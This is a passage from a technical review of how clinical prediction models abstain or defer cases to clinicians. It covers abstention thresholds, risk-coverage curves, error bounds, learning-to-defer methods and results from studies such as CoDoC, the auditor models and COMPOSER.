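Chow's rule uses only the average risk, so a patient with a predicted risk of 2% falls in the silent range even if the training data included no similar patients. Developers therefore need to add other conditions for abstaining. The waiting policy of Soleimani and colleagues, for example, also used the width of the risk interval.

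Developers can set a limit for unfamiliar patients by deciding what share of familiar patients they will let the model abstain on. If that share is 2%, they score a random sample of held-out familiar patients and put the limit at the 98th percentile of the scores. They should then check that predictions are worse beyond the limit. If they aren't, as with the men that Ulmer and colleagues left out of training, abstaining on these patients uses up clinicians' time without preventing errors.

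A limit for thin records needs a measure of how much is missing. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, use the weighted share of variables that staff recorded:

share = Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 if variable j is in the record and 0 if it isn't, and training sets the weights aⱼ. If lactate had a weight of 3, blood pressure and heart rate 2 each, and temperature 1, a record without lactate would score 63% and one without temperature 88%. The formula was designed for triage, where all the measurements are recent. On a ward it would count a day-old lactate as fully present, so developers could replace mⱼ with a weight that falls as the value ages, as COMPOSER does with its inputs.

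Developers can choose the abstention threshold by comparing the model's errors on held-out data at different deferral rates. Recalibrating the model for sparse records first may reduce the number of patients deferred.

These conditions overlap. If the risk range selects 12% of patients, the unfamiliarity limit 2% and the thin-record limit 8%, the combined rule selects between 12% and 22%. A hospital with 200 patients and time for 20 reviews a day can defer only 10%.

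Raising C_defer is one way to fit deferrals to the available time, since each review takes time from another patient. In the four-group example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces deferrals from 180 to 150. Patients arrive throughout the day, so the system can't rank them all in advance. Developers therefore have to set C_defer from past data and plan for days when demand is higher than expected.

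When no reviewer is available, the system can either send an alert or not for a familiar patient whose risk falls in the deferral range, depending on which would do less harm. It should still give no prediction for an unfamiliar patient, because a lack of reviewers doesn't make the model's estimate any more reliable. In that case, the system abstains without deferring, and the screen should show ward staff that the patient has no score.

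Qiang and colleagues try to limit deferrals during training. Their model gives each case a confidence between 0 and 1, and training adds the penalty

β × max(0, κ − average confidence)²

where κ is the target coverage and β sets the strength of the penalty. This controls the average confidence, not the share of cases above the threshold. If κ is 0.9 and every case has a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.95 would defer every patient. Developers therefore still need held-out data to set the threshold.

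### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a model abstains more often. Developers rank held-out cases from most to least certain, calculate the error rate among the most certain 10%, 20% and so on, and plot it against coverage. The error rate falls as coverage falls if the uncertainty score is useful, and stays flat on average if the score is random.

For example, if a model makes ten predictions and only the seventh and tenth most certain are wrong, selective risk is 20% at full coverage, 11% at 90%, 13% at 80%, 14% at 70%, and zero at 60% or less. The area under the curve is the average risk over all ten levels of coverage, which is 0.06. The area would be 0.03 if the two errors were the least certain predictions, 0.20 on average if the order were random, and 0.49 if the errors were the most certain predictions.

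The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on both the model's overall error rate and how well its uncertainty score separates errors from correct predictions, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can have a smaller area even if its uncertainty score is worse. The area also weights 10% and 90% coverage equally, although few hospitals would use a model that abstained on nine patients in ten. The selective risk at the coverage a hospital plans to use is more informative.

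Before comparing uncertainty scores, developers can check whether their target is achievable. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use a simple limit for this. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed

min(1, p / c)

because abstaining doesn't create any new right answers. A model with 80% accuracy can reach at most 89% at a coverage of 90%. To reach 95%, it would have to reduce coverage to 84% or less, even with a perfect uncertainty score.

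Jiang and colleagues applied the limit to eight small language models that diagnosed rare diseases from patients' clinical findings. On the rarest diseases, the best model ranked the right diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases, so its accuracy at 10% coverage could be at most 46%, below their reference target of 50%. The models were much more accurate on less rare diseases (about 40% for the best), so a pooled accuracy would have hidden the problem.

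### Bounding selective risk

A low error rate in held-out data may be partly luck, especially if developers tried many thresholds. Kompa and colleagues describe methods that let developers specify a maximum selective risk and the probability of meeting it. A binomial bound provides this guarantee for a threshold chosen in advance.

If the model answers n held-out cases and gets k wrong, the 95% upper bound is the largest error rate r for which

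P(k or fewer errors in n cases, if the error rate is r) ≥ 0.05

With 10 errors in 500 answered cases, the observed selective risk is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.4%. With 2 errors in 100 cases, the observed risk is the same but the bound is about 6%. Developers can lower the threshold, and so raise coverage, until the bound reaches the highest risk they will accept.

Trying several thresholds on the same data weakens the guarantee, because one of them may look good by chance. Developers can choose the threshold on one set of patients and calculate the bound on another. Or they can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the bound for 10 errors in 500 cases rises to about 4.5%.

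The bound holds only for patients like those in the held-out data. Suppose selective risk is 1.5% for dense records and 6.5% for sparse ones, and 10% of the answered cases have sparse records, so overall selective risk is 2%. If a change in test ordering raises that share to 50%, overall risk rises to 4%, above the bound of 3.4%, even though the model performs as well as before within each group.

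Treating hourly predictions as independent can make the bound far too low. If the model makes 24 predictions for each of 500 patients and gets 2% of the 12,000 wrong, the bound comes out at about 2.2%. But if the model is either right or wrong about a patient for the whole day, the data contain only 10 errors in 500 independent cases, and the bound is again 3.4%. Developers can avoid this by sampling one hour per patient, or by counting each patient as one case and recording whether the model made any error.

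When events are rare, a model can also meet a bound on the overall error rate while missing every event. If 3% of patients have the event, a model that never raises an alert has an error rate of 3% and satisfies a limit of 5%. Developers therefore need a separate bound on the share of events the model misses, and they need enough events to make that bound tight. If the model misses 2 of the 20 events among its answered cases, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the upper bound on the share missed is 28%, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 72%.

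### Abstention compared with chance in a blood-gas study

Random abstention is a useful baseline because it reduces coverage without selecting harder cases. *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients* (Dong, Xu-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) uses this baseline to evaluate a model for children on ventilators at a Los Angeles hospital. Between blood samples, the model estimates blood pH and carbon dioxide from the previous sample and bedside readings such as exhaled carbon dioxide and ventilator settings. If the model abstains, staff can take a new sample.

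The model for predicting pH was built on 12,344 samples from 1,883 patients and validated on 4,030 later samples from 286 other patients. The uncertainty score was the variance of the predictions from separate models trained on different parts of the first data set. The goal was a threshold that would bring the 95th percentile of the pH error to 0.1 or less without abstaining on more than half of the patients, and the abstention rate was set at 25%.

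The 95th percentiles of the error in the validation data were:

| Samples | Before abstention | After abstention |
|---|---|---|
| pH, all | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| pH below 7.3 | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| pH from 7.3 to 7.45 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| pH 7.45 or above | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Carbon dioxide, all (mmHg) | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Carbon dioxide from 60 to 120 mmHg | 18.0 | 13.5 |

Abstaining at random on the same share of samples brought no improvement, so the uncertainty score carries information about errors. This comparison appears to use the same data Dong and colleagues used to choose the threshold, so it is weaker evidence than the validation results.

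Abstaining on a quarter of the estimates reduced the largest pH errors by about 9% overall, less than the 15% improvement that the abstract reports. This is a modest benefit for losing that many estimates, and the validation data already met the target of 0.1 before any abstention. Abstaining helped more for children with a low pH or high carbon dioxide, whose ventilator settings may need to change.

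### Triage with incomplete evidence

Qiang and colleagues tested CRS-Triage on records from emergency departments, where triage staff have little information and must act quickly. The model assigns patients to one of five levels of urgency, using their demographics, vital signs and a short description of why they came. The larger of the two data sets, MIMIC-IV-ED, has 418,100 visits. The other, MC-MED, provides an independent test.

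The model makes one prediction from the structured data and another from the text, then combines them, giving less weight to a source that seems unreliable. The inputs to its confidence score include the weighted share of recorded variables, the reliability of the text, the agreement between the two predictions and the gap between the two most likely urgency levels. Training penalizes assigning too low an urgency (under-triage) three times as heavily per level as assigning too high an urgency (over-triage).

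In the main comparison, most of the abstention rules used the same CRS-Triage predictions, so differences between them come from the choice of cases to defer. Only SelectiveNet made its own predictions. The average penalties at 80% coverage were:

| Abstention rule | MIMIC-IV-ED | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest level | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Model's certainty in the combined evidence | 0.267 | 0.315 |
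| SelectiveNet | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Expected cost of a triage error | 0.239 | 0.283 |
| CRS-Triage confidence | 0.208 | 0.247 |

Ranking cases by the probability of the most likely level, the counterpart of distance from 50%, did worst in both data sets. Ranking them by expected cost did much better, and adding information about the quality of the evidence improved the results further. At 90% coverage, the CRS-Triage score still had the lowest penalties, but its advantage over the expected-cost rule was smaller (0.291 against 0.307 in MIMIC-IV-ED).

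In MC-MED, CRS-Triage assigned the wrong level to 27.5% of patients at full coverage and to 17.1% of those it answered at 80% coverage. The 20% of patients it deferred therefore accounted for about half of the errors it made at full coverage. The areas under the risk–coverage curve were 0.139 in MIMIC-IV-ED and 0.158 in MC-MED. If these areas use the error rate as the risk, they are about halfway between the values for random and perfect ordering.

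The evidence on incomplete records is weaker. Qiang and colleagues hid half of the recorded structured variables at random and found that the reliability score fell, but this was inevitable because the score is a weighted share of recorded variables. They did not report how many errors remained among the answered cases afterward. Removing the reliability scores from the model raised the penalty at 80% coverage by 0.041 in MIMIC-IV-ED. This is better evidence that the scores help, although they affect the predictions as well as the abstentions. The study was retrospective, and no clinicians reviewed the deferred cases.

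### When abstaining lowers the AUROC

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that abstention can make a model's results look worse. They tested five models that identify 25 conditions, such as pneumonia, kidney failure and shock, using intensive-care records and chest X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplies data for the MIMIC databases. One model used only the records, another used only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined both. Every patient had both kinds of data, so the study did not test abstention when one is missing.

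Their abstention rule withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. They calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for the remaining cases at each threshold and summarised the results across thresholds as the selective AUROC. If uncertain predictions are harder to rank correctly, selective AUROC should exceed ordinary AUROC. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions, with overall expected calibration error in percentage points.

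| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.32 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.54 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse with loss upweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |
| MedFuse with group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.31 |

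Averaged across conditions, selective AUROC was lower than AUROC for all five basic models. For MedFuse, selective AUROC was higher than AUROC for all eight conditions present in more than 28% of the training cases, but for only two of the 17 rarer ones. For acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, which was present in 8% of cases, AUROC was 0.856 and selective AUROC was 0.560.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute these failures to miscalibration within classes. For MedFuse, they report an average calibration error of 49 points among patients who had a condition and 9 points among those who did not. But separating patients by their true outcome can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone a risk of 7%. Its prediction for every patient is then "no" with 93% confidence, which is an error of 93 points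 for those who have the condition and 7 points for those who don't. For gastrointestinal haemorrhage, present in 7% of cases, MedFuse's errors were 90 and 7 points. Conditions with larger errors among affected patients tended to have lower selective AUROCs, but the rarity of those conditions could explain both.

Abstention can lower the AUROC of a calibrated model, as the four-group example shows. The AUROC for all 1,000 patients is 0.86. Withholding the 50 predictions closest to 50% removes the 24 highest-ranked of the 47 events. The remaining events are harder to distinguish from the non-events, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. Yet the error rate, counting predictions above 50% as "yes" and the rest as "no", improves from 4.3% to 2.4%. The AUROC falls because the mix of patients changes, while the predictions for the remaining patients stay the same.

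Removing easy negatives has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives 80 healthy patients a risk of 1%, 20 healthy patients 30% and 10 sick patients 20%. A sick patient ranks above a healthy one in 80% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. If 60 of the healthy patients at 1% have thin records and the model abstains on them, 20 healthy patients remain at each risk, and the AUROC falls to 0.50 even though no patient's score has changed. Abstaining on thin records could easily remove patients like these, because staff run fewer tests on patients who seem well.

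Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error slightly, from 2.08 to 1.97, but left the selective AUROC unchanged. Scaling preserves the order of patients both by predicted risk and by how close that risk is to 50%, so at any given coverage the model made predictions for the same patients and ranked them in the same order.

Loss upweighting makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more during training, which raises the predicted risks. If each patient with the condition counts w times as much, a model that fits the weighted data well multiplies the odds by w. For a condition that affects 8% of patients, a weight of 11.5 has this effect:

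| Risk before upweighting | Risk after upweighting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 8% | 50% |
| 40% | 88% |

Before upweighting, an entropy rule abstains first on the patient at 40%. Afterwards, it abstains first on the patient at 8% and keeps the other two, who are easier to tell apart. Upweighting can therefore raise selective AUROC while worsening calibration, because it also makes the predicted risks far too high. Group-aware priors, which also adjust training for under-represented groups, gave a smaller gain and an even larger calibration error.

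The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. With upweighting, MedFuse's selective AUROC rose for all 17 conditions present in less than 24% of training cases and fell for all eight more common ones. For acute cerebrovascular disease, it rose from 0.560 to 0.872. Average risks for the common conditions were already closer to 50%, so they needed less correction and upweighting may have overcorrected them. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains, which come from a single benchmark, as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant.

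A hospital can change which patients a model defers without retraining it to give inflated risks. It can show clinicians the calibrated risk p and rank patients for deferral by a separate score, such as min(10p, 1 − p), which weights a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It should judge the result by the number of missed events, false alarms and deferrals instead of selective AUROC.

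### What to report about an abstaining model

A report on an abstaining model should state how many events occurred among the deferred cases. In the four-group example, the cost-based rule with thresholds of 5% and 50% gives:

| Action | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 800 | 8 |
| Deferral | 180 | 27 |
| Alert | 20 | 12 |

The deferred patients make up 18% of the total but have 57% of the events. Among the cases where the model makes a prediction, it catches 12 of 20 events, a sensitivity of 60%. Over all patients, its alerts catch only 12 of 47, or 26%. If clinicians recognised every event among the deferred cases, the model and clinicians together would catch 39 of 47, or 83%. The report should therefore state whether sensitivity over all patients counts the deferred events as missed, as caught, or according to what clinicians decided.

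Studies should also report coverage by group, including groups defined by record completeness. An overall coverage of 82% among 1,000 patients could mean 90% for 800 patients with dense records and 50% for 200 with sparse ones. Each group's coverage should appear next to its number of events and its sensitivity, since a model can reach a low selective risk by abstaining on most patients in a group it predicts poorly.

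## Handing the case to a clinician

Deferring a case helps only if the clinician is more likely than the model to be right about it, by enough to justify the clinician's time. A lower error rate among the cases the model keeps doesn't show this. Suppose a model answers yes or no for 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. It then defers the 200 cases it is least certain about, and clinicians get 60% of those right, or 120. Accuracy across all 1,000 patients improves only if the model would have gotten fewer than 120 of those 200 right.

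| Cases | Patients | Right if the model answers all | Right with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Deferred | 200 | 140 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

The model's accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 90% to 95%, but the combined accuracy of model and clinicians falls to 88%. Clinicians would have to be right about more than 70% of the deferred cases for the combination to beat the model alone. Developers can miss this problem if they know only the clinicians' average accuracy and assume it holds for deferred cases. If that average is 85%, they will expect a combined accuracy of 93%.

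Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), volunteers looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Individual labellers had classified 96% of photographs correctly in general, but the study's participants were right on only 58% of the photographs that a model had deferred when they saw no message about the model. They also did worse on photographs that the model had misclassified.

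If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the system should defer a patient with data x when

P(clinician right | x) − c > P(model right | x)

where c is the cost of the clinician's time, measured in errors. The earlier threshold rule used one deferral cost for everyone, but here the benefit of deferral depends on how well clinicians do with each kind of patient.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on uncertainty uses only the model's chance of being right. Learning to defer also estimates the clinician's chance, from past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) present a way to do this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They treat "defer" as an extra answer, so that a network for a yes-or-no question has three outputs, which add up to 1. For each training case, the network minimises

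loss = −log q(true answer) − m × log q(defer)

where q is the network's output and m is 1 if the clinician was right about that case and 0 if not. The loss always rewards the true answer, and it rewards deferral only when the clinician was right. With enough data and a flexible network, the outputs become

q(answer) = P(answer | x) / (1 + P(clinician right | x))

q(defer) = P(clinician right | x) / (1 + P(clinician right | x))

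The network chooses the largest output, so it defers when the clinician is more likely to be right than its best answer. Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is 30%, so "no" is right 70% of the time. If clinicians are right about 80% of such patients, the outputs are 0.39 for "no", 0.17 for "yes" and 0.44 for deferral, so the network defers. If clinicians are right about only 60%, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network answers "no". An uncertainty threshold would treat both situations the same way because the risk is 30% in each.

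Training a simple model's predictions and deferrals together also lets it concentrate on patients whom clinicians judge badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 simulated data sets with two groups, where the expert was as good as possible on one group. Their comparison method trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the expert would be right. Joint training raised the combined accuracy of model and expert by 6.4 percentage points over this method (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only when the model learned its predictions without the cases the expert got right. A model trained this way may be useless for those cases when no clinician is available.

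Each training case must include the record, the true outcome and the decision a clinician made without the model's help. The clinician's decision is usually the scarcest of these. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 training photographs, so they trained a model to predict whether the human would err on the rest. Their simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% but deferred 48% of the photographs. The comparison method deferred only 21% but reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

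In medicine, past decisions also change the outcomes that developers use to judge them. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevents a collapse, the nurse's correct decision looks like a false alarm in the record.

A learned deferral rule can become wrong when the clinicians change. In the sepsis example, deferral gains 10 percentage points of accuracy when clinicians are right 80% of the time. If less experienced night staff are right only 60% of the time, the same rule loses 10 points, even though the patients and the model are unchanged. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the problem of varying experts. To update its rule, a hospital needs new decisions that clinicians made without the model's help, including on cases the model would normally answer. It could get them by asking clinicians to record a judgement before they see the model's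 score.

### Deferral in medical imaging

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), which works with a finished diagnostic model that the hospital can't retrain. CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these, it estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician diagnosed it. It can then calculate at which scores the clinician does better than the model. It smooths the four distributions because positive cases are scarce. With only 243 cancers among the 12,169 British mammography cases used to fit the rule, many different thresholds would have fitted equally well.

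Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In normal practice, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC used the model's prediction alone for some cases and sent the rest through this process.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
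| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting for specificity did better than the readers in both columns. The setting for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers but wrongly recalled about 250 more women. Dvijotham and colleagues count the second setting's specificity as no worse than the readers' because they allow a margin of 5 percentage points, which is generous when the readers' false positive rate is only 3.9%.

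For tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial models. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A confidence score may not contain enough information to identify the cases where a clinician would do better.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver scarring that also chooses between a model and a radiologist. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

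The CoDoC results come from stored readings by clinicians who didn't know a system would later select their cases. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The results show that a good choice between model and clinician is possible in principle, but clinicians may decide differently once they know the model has deferred.

### What the clinician sees

If the screen shows nothing when the model abstains on the patient with the twelve-hour-old lactate, staff might assume that the system found no problem. With a "cannot predict" message, as with COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label, they could see that the model abstained, but not why.

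The screen could also give the reason. A clinician who sees "No score: last lactate 12 hours ago" might order a new blood test, whereas one who sees "No score: model not trained on pregnant patients" would assess the patient without the model. Finally, the screen could show the score with a warning. Kompa and colleagues point out that a physician who sees high uncertainty can discount the prediction, but this works only if the physician can ignore a number already on the screen.

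Bondi and colleagues tested four of the possible combinations with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 20 with each type of message.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages reported by Bondi and colleagues. Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. Without a deferral message, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified.

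The researchers selected the photographs so that the model's predictions were right for exactly half of them. With the same gains and losses, showing the prediction would help if the model were right in more than 63% of deferred cases. In the full test data, it was right in 58% of them. If a hospital model is still right in 80% of the cases where it abstains, showing its score with a warning might therefore work better than withholding it.

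Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested deferral on clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using cases based on real records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, several of these or none, and the model gave a separate score for each condition. Every clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw all the model's scores. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead.

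The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the model's scores were likely to mislead.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. This is the best available evidence that clinicians can take a deferral as reassurance. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to other diagnoses. If the model showed a high score for heart failure and deferred on pneumonia, a clinician might settle on heart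 failure. A sepsis model with a single score would not cause this second problem.

The cases without the model always came first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the increase in missed treatments, which was about as large in the group that saw no deferrals. After deferral, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A real abstention rule would make more mistakes, so it would probably give clinicians less protection from misleading scores.

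Neither experiment tested a message that gave the reason for a deferral. A message such as "No score because lactate is 12 hours old. This does not mean low risk" addresses the misreading, but a hospital would need to test it with its own staff.

### Hiding doubtful predictions in two emergency departments

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues simulated using a second model, the auditor, to hide a first model's doubtful predictions from clinicians. They used emergency department records from Boston (the MIMIC-IV databases) and from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The task at triage was to predict whether a patient would die or enter intensive care within 24 hours (393,576 records in Boston and 60,361 at Vanderbilt). The task at discharge was to predict whether the patient would return within 30 days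 (363,145 records in Boston and about 58,800 at Vanderbilt).

The main predictor was a set of boosted trees. Brown and colleagues compared three auditors:

- a logistic regression that predicts whether the boosted trees are wrong, from their predicted risk, their uncertainty and the clinician's own decision
- a decision-tree method called QUEST that predicts whether the boosted trees are wrong
- the same QUEST method, trained to predict whether the boosted trees are highly uncertain.

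The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the model were simulated. A simulated clinician always accepted a prediction of higher risk than the original decision implied if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, the clinician accepted such predictions 20% of the time. The clinician never accepted a prediction of lower risk. If the auditor hid a prediction, the original decision stood.

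The table gives the average area under the ROC curve over 30 random divisions of the data.

| Method | Triage, Boston | Triage, Vanderbilt | Discharge, Boston | Discharge, Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.927 | 0.905 |
| Clinicians, all predictions shown | 0.837 | 0.796 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Likely errors hidden (logistic regression) | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.905 |
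| Likely errors hidden (QUEST) | 0.806 | 0.775 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| High uncertainty hidden (QUEST) | 0.807 | 0.773 | 0.916 | 0.914 |

At triage, the boosted trees were better than the clinicians, and hiding predictions removed most of the benefit of showing them. At discharge, the clinicians were better, and hiding predictions prevented most or all of the harm from showing them. Vanderbilt was the only place where an auditor did better than both clinicians alone and clinicians who saw every prediction. The logistic regression scored exactly the same there as clinicians alone, so it probably hid nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision.

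Brown and colleagues also simulated a predictor that was right 95% of the time. Showing all its predictions at triage in Vanderbilt raised the area to 0.941, but with the auditors it was between 0.772 and 0.842. An auditor can therefore do harm by hiding good advice. The discharge results also need caution because the outcome may partly overlap with the decision to admit. About half of the patients counted as returning within 30 days, and clinicians' decisions predicted this remarkably well.

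The auditors learned from the boosted trees' predictions on the same patients used to train those trees. A flexible model usually makes fewer errors on its training patients than on new ones, say 4% rather than 12%, so an auditor has too few errors to learn from and may learn the wrong patterns. Brown and colleagues tested the whole system on separate patients, so this doesn't inflate the results in the table, but it could have made the auditors worse. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the training data into five parts, training the predictor on four, recording its errors on the fifth, and repeating this for each part in turn. Every patient's error record then comes from a model that wasn't trained on that patient.

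The simulation assumes that clinicians don't respond to a hidden prediction, so it can't show how they would. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption. The simulated clinicians also ignored every reassuring prediction, so a wrongly low score could never cause a missed case. Much of the harm at discharge depends on the rule that clinicians always accept a high-risk prediction for certain patients. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate for other patients and found similar results, but they did not test the simulation without its main rules. They recommend a trial that compares showing clinicians all predictions, selected predictions and no predictions.

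### When deferrals overload staff

The clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases may depend on how many cases they receive. In the example at the start of this section, suppose they get 75% of deferred cases right when they have enough time and 65% when they are rushed. Combined accuracy with deferral is then 91% with enough time and 89% without it, compared with 90% for the model alone.

There is little direct evidence on whether deferrals overload clinicians. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review, reports that interruptions, including AI alerts, disrupt physicians' work and lead to errors. A deferral that interrupts a physician could have the same effect. Workloads fell in the imaging studies because radiologists would otherwise have read every scan, but on a ward, an hourly message that the model can't assess a patient adds work.

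The system could avoid some interruptions by showing a deferral in the record, where staff will see it on their next review, and sending a message only if the patient needs attention sooner. It could also combine repeated deferrals for the same missing test into one request.

### Unequal deferral

Deferral can make decisions less fair even when the clinician treats groups almost equally. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with a model that identified offensive tweets and a simulated expert who was right 90% of the time for every group. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets, and the expert alone did so 3 points more often. When the system used the answer from whichever of the two seemed more reliable, based on separately trained confidence estimates, the gap rose to 45 points.

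This can happen when a model assigns high confidence to its mistakes about one group and low confidence to its mistakes about another, so that only the mistakes about the second group reach the expert. Similarly, a hospital model that replaces missing test results with normal values could confidently underestimate the risk for patients who have had few tests.

Brown and colleagues measured fairness by race, age and gender, using

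½ × |difference in true positive rates| + ½ × |difference in false positive rates|

If a system catches 80% of events in one group and 70% in another, and its false positive rates are 20% and 14%, the gaps of 10 and 6 percentage points average to 8. When the predictor was better than the clinicians, at least one auditor improved on the clinicians' performance without making decisions less fair. When the clinicians were better, they were either fairer than at least one auditor or not significantly different in fairness. Hiding uncertain predictions was the fairest of the three approaches in four of eight comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

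This measure concerns final decisions, so it doesn't show whether the auditor hid predictions more often for some groups. Brown and colleagues warn that if the predictor does badly for one group, an auditor could learn to hide all its predictions for that group.

Groups with sparser records are a concern, but the evidence on them is weak. In simulated data from Anthonio and colleagues, an uncertainty threshold would have deferred a larger share of patients at rural and primary care facilities, even though the model did not make more mistakes about them. Whether deferral harms these patients depends on who receives the case, since a small hospital may have no specialist on duty at night. Developers should therefore measure the share of each group that the model defers and compare each group's final decisions with and without deferral.

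## Evidence and oversight in hospital use

Studies of stored records can't show how staff respond when a live model alerts, abstains or does neither. Outcome data from live use are available for COMPOSER, the sepsis model that labels some cases indeterminate. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared septic patients before and after COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments.

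### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

From 7 December 2022, COMPOSER calculated each patient's sepsis risk every hour. If the risk passed a threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse next opened the patient's chart. The nurse could answer that they suspected no infection, that sepsis care was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

The study included 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER was deployed and 1,152 from the 145 days after. Boussina and colleagues fitted a time-series model to the earlier period and used it to estimate what would have happened in the later period without COMPOSER, allowing for season, patient volume, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were.

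| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER (95% interval) | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Rise in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.6 to 3.8) | 3.56 |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7% to 34.2%) | 31.8% |

The sepsis bundle includes lactate tests, blood cultures, early antibiotics and fluids. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 more survivors.

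More than half of that difference comes from the time-series model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. The estimate is plausible, because the later period was mostly winter, when septic patients do worse. But recorded mortality fell by only 0.8 points, and a simple comparison of the two periods gives a 95% interval from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of nearly 3.

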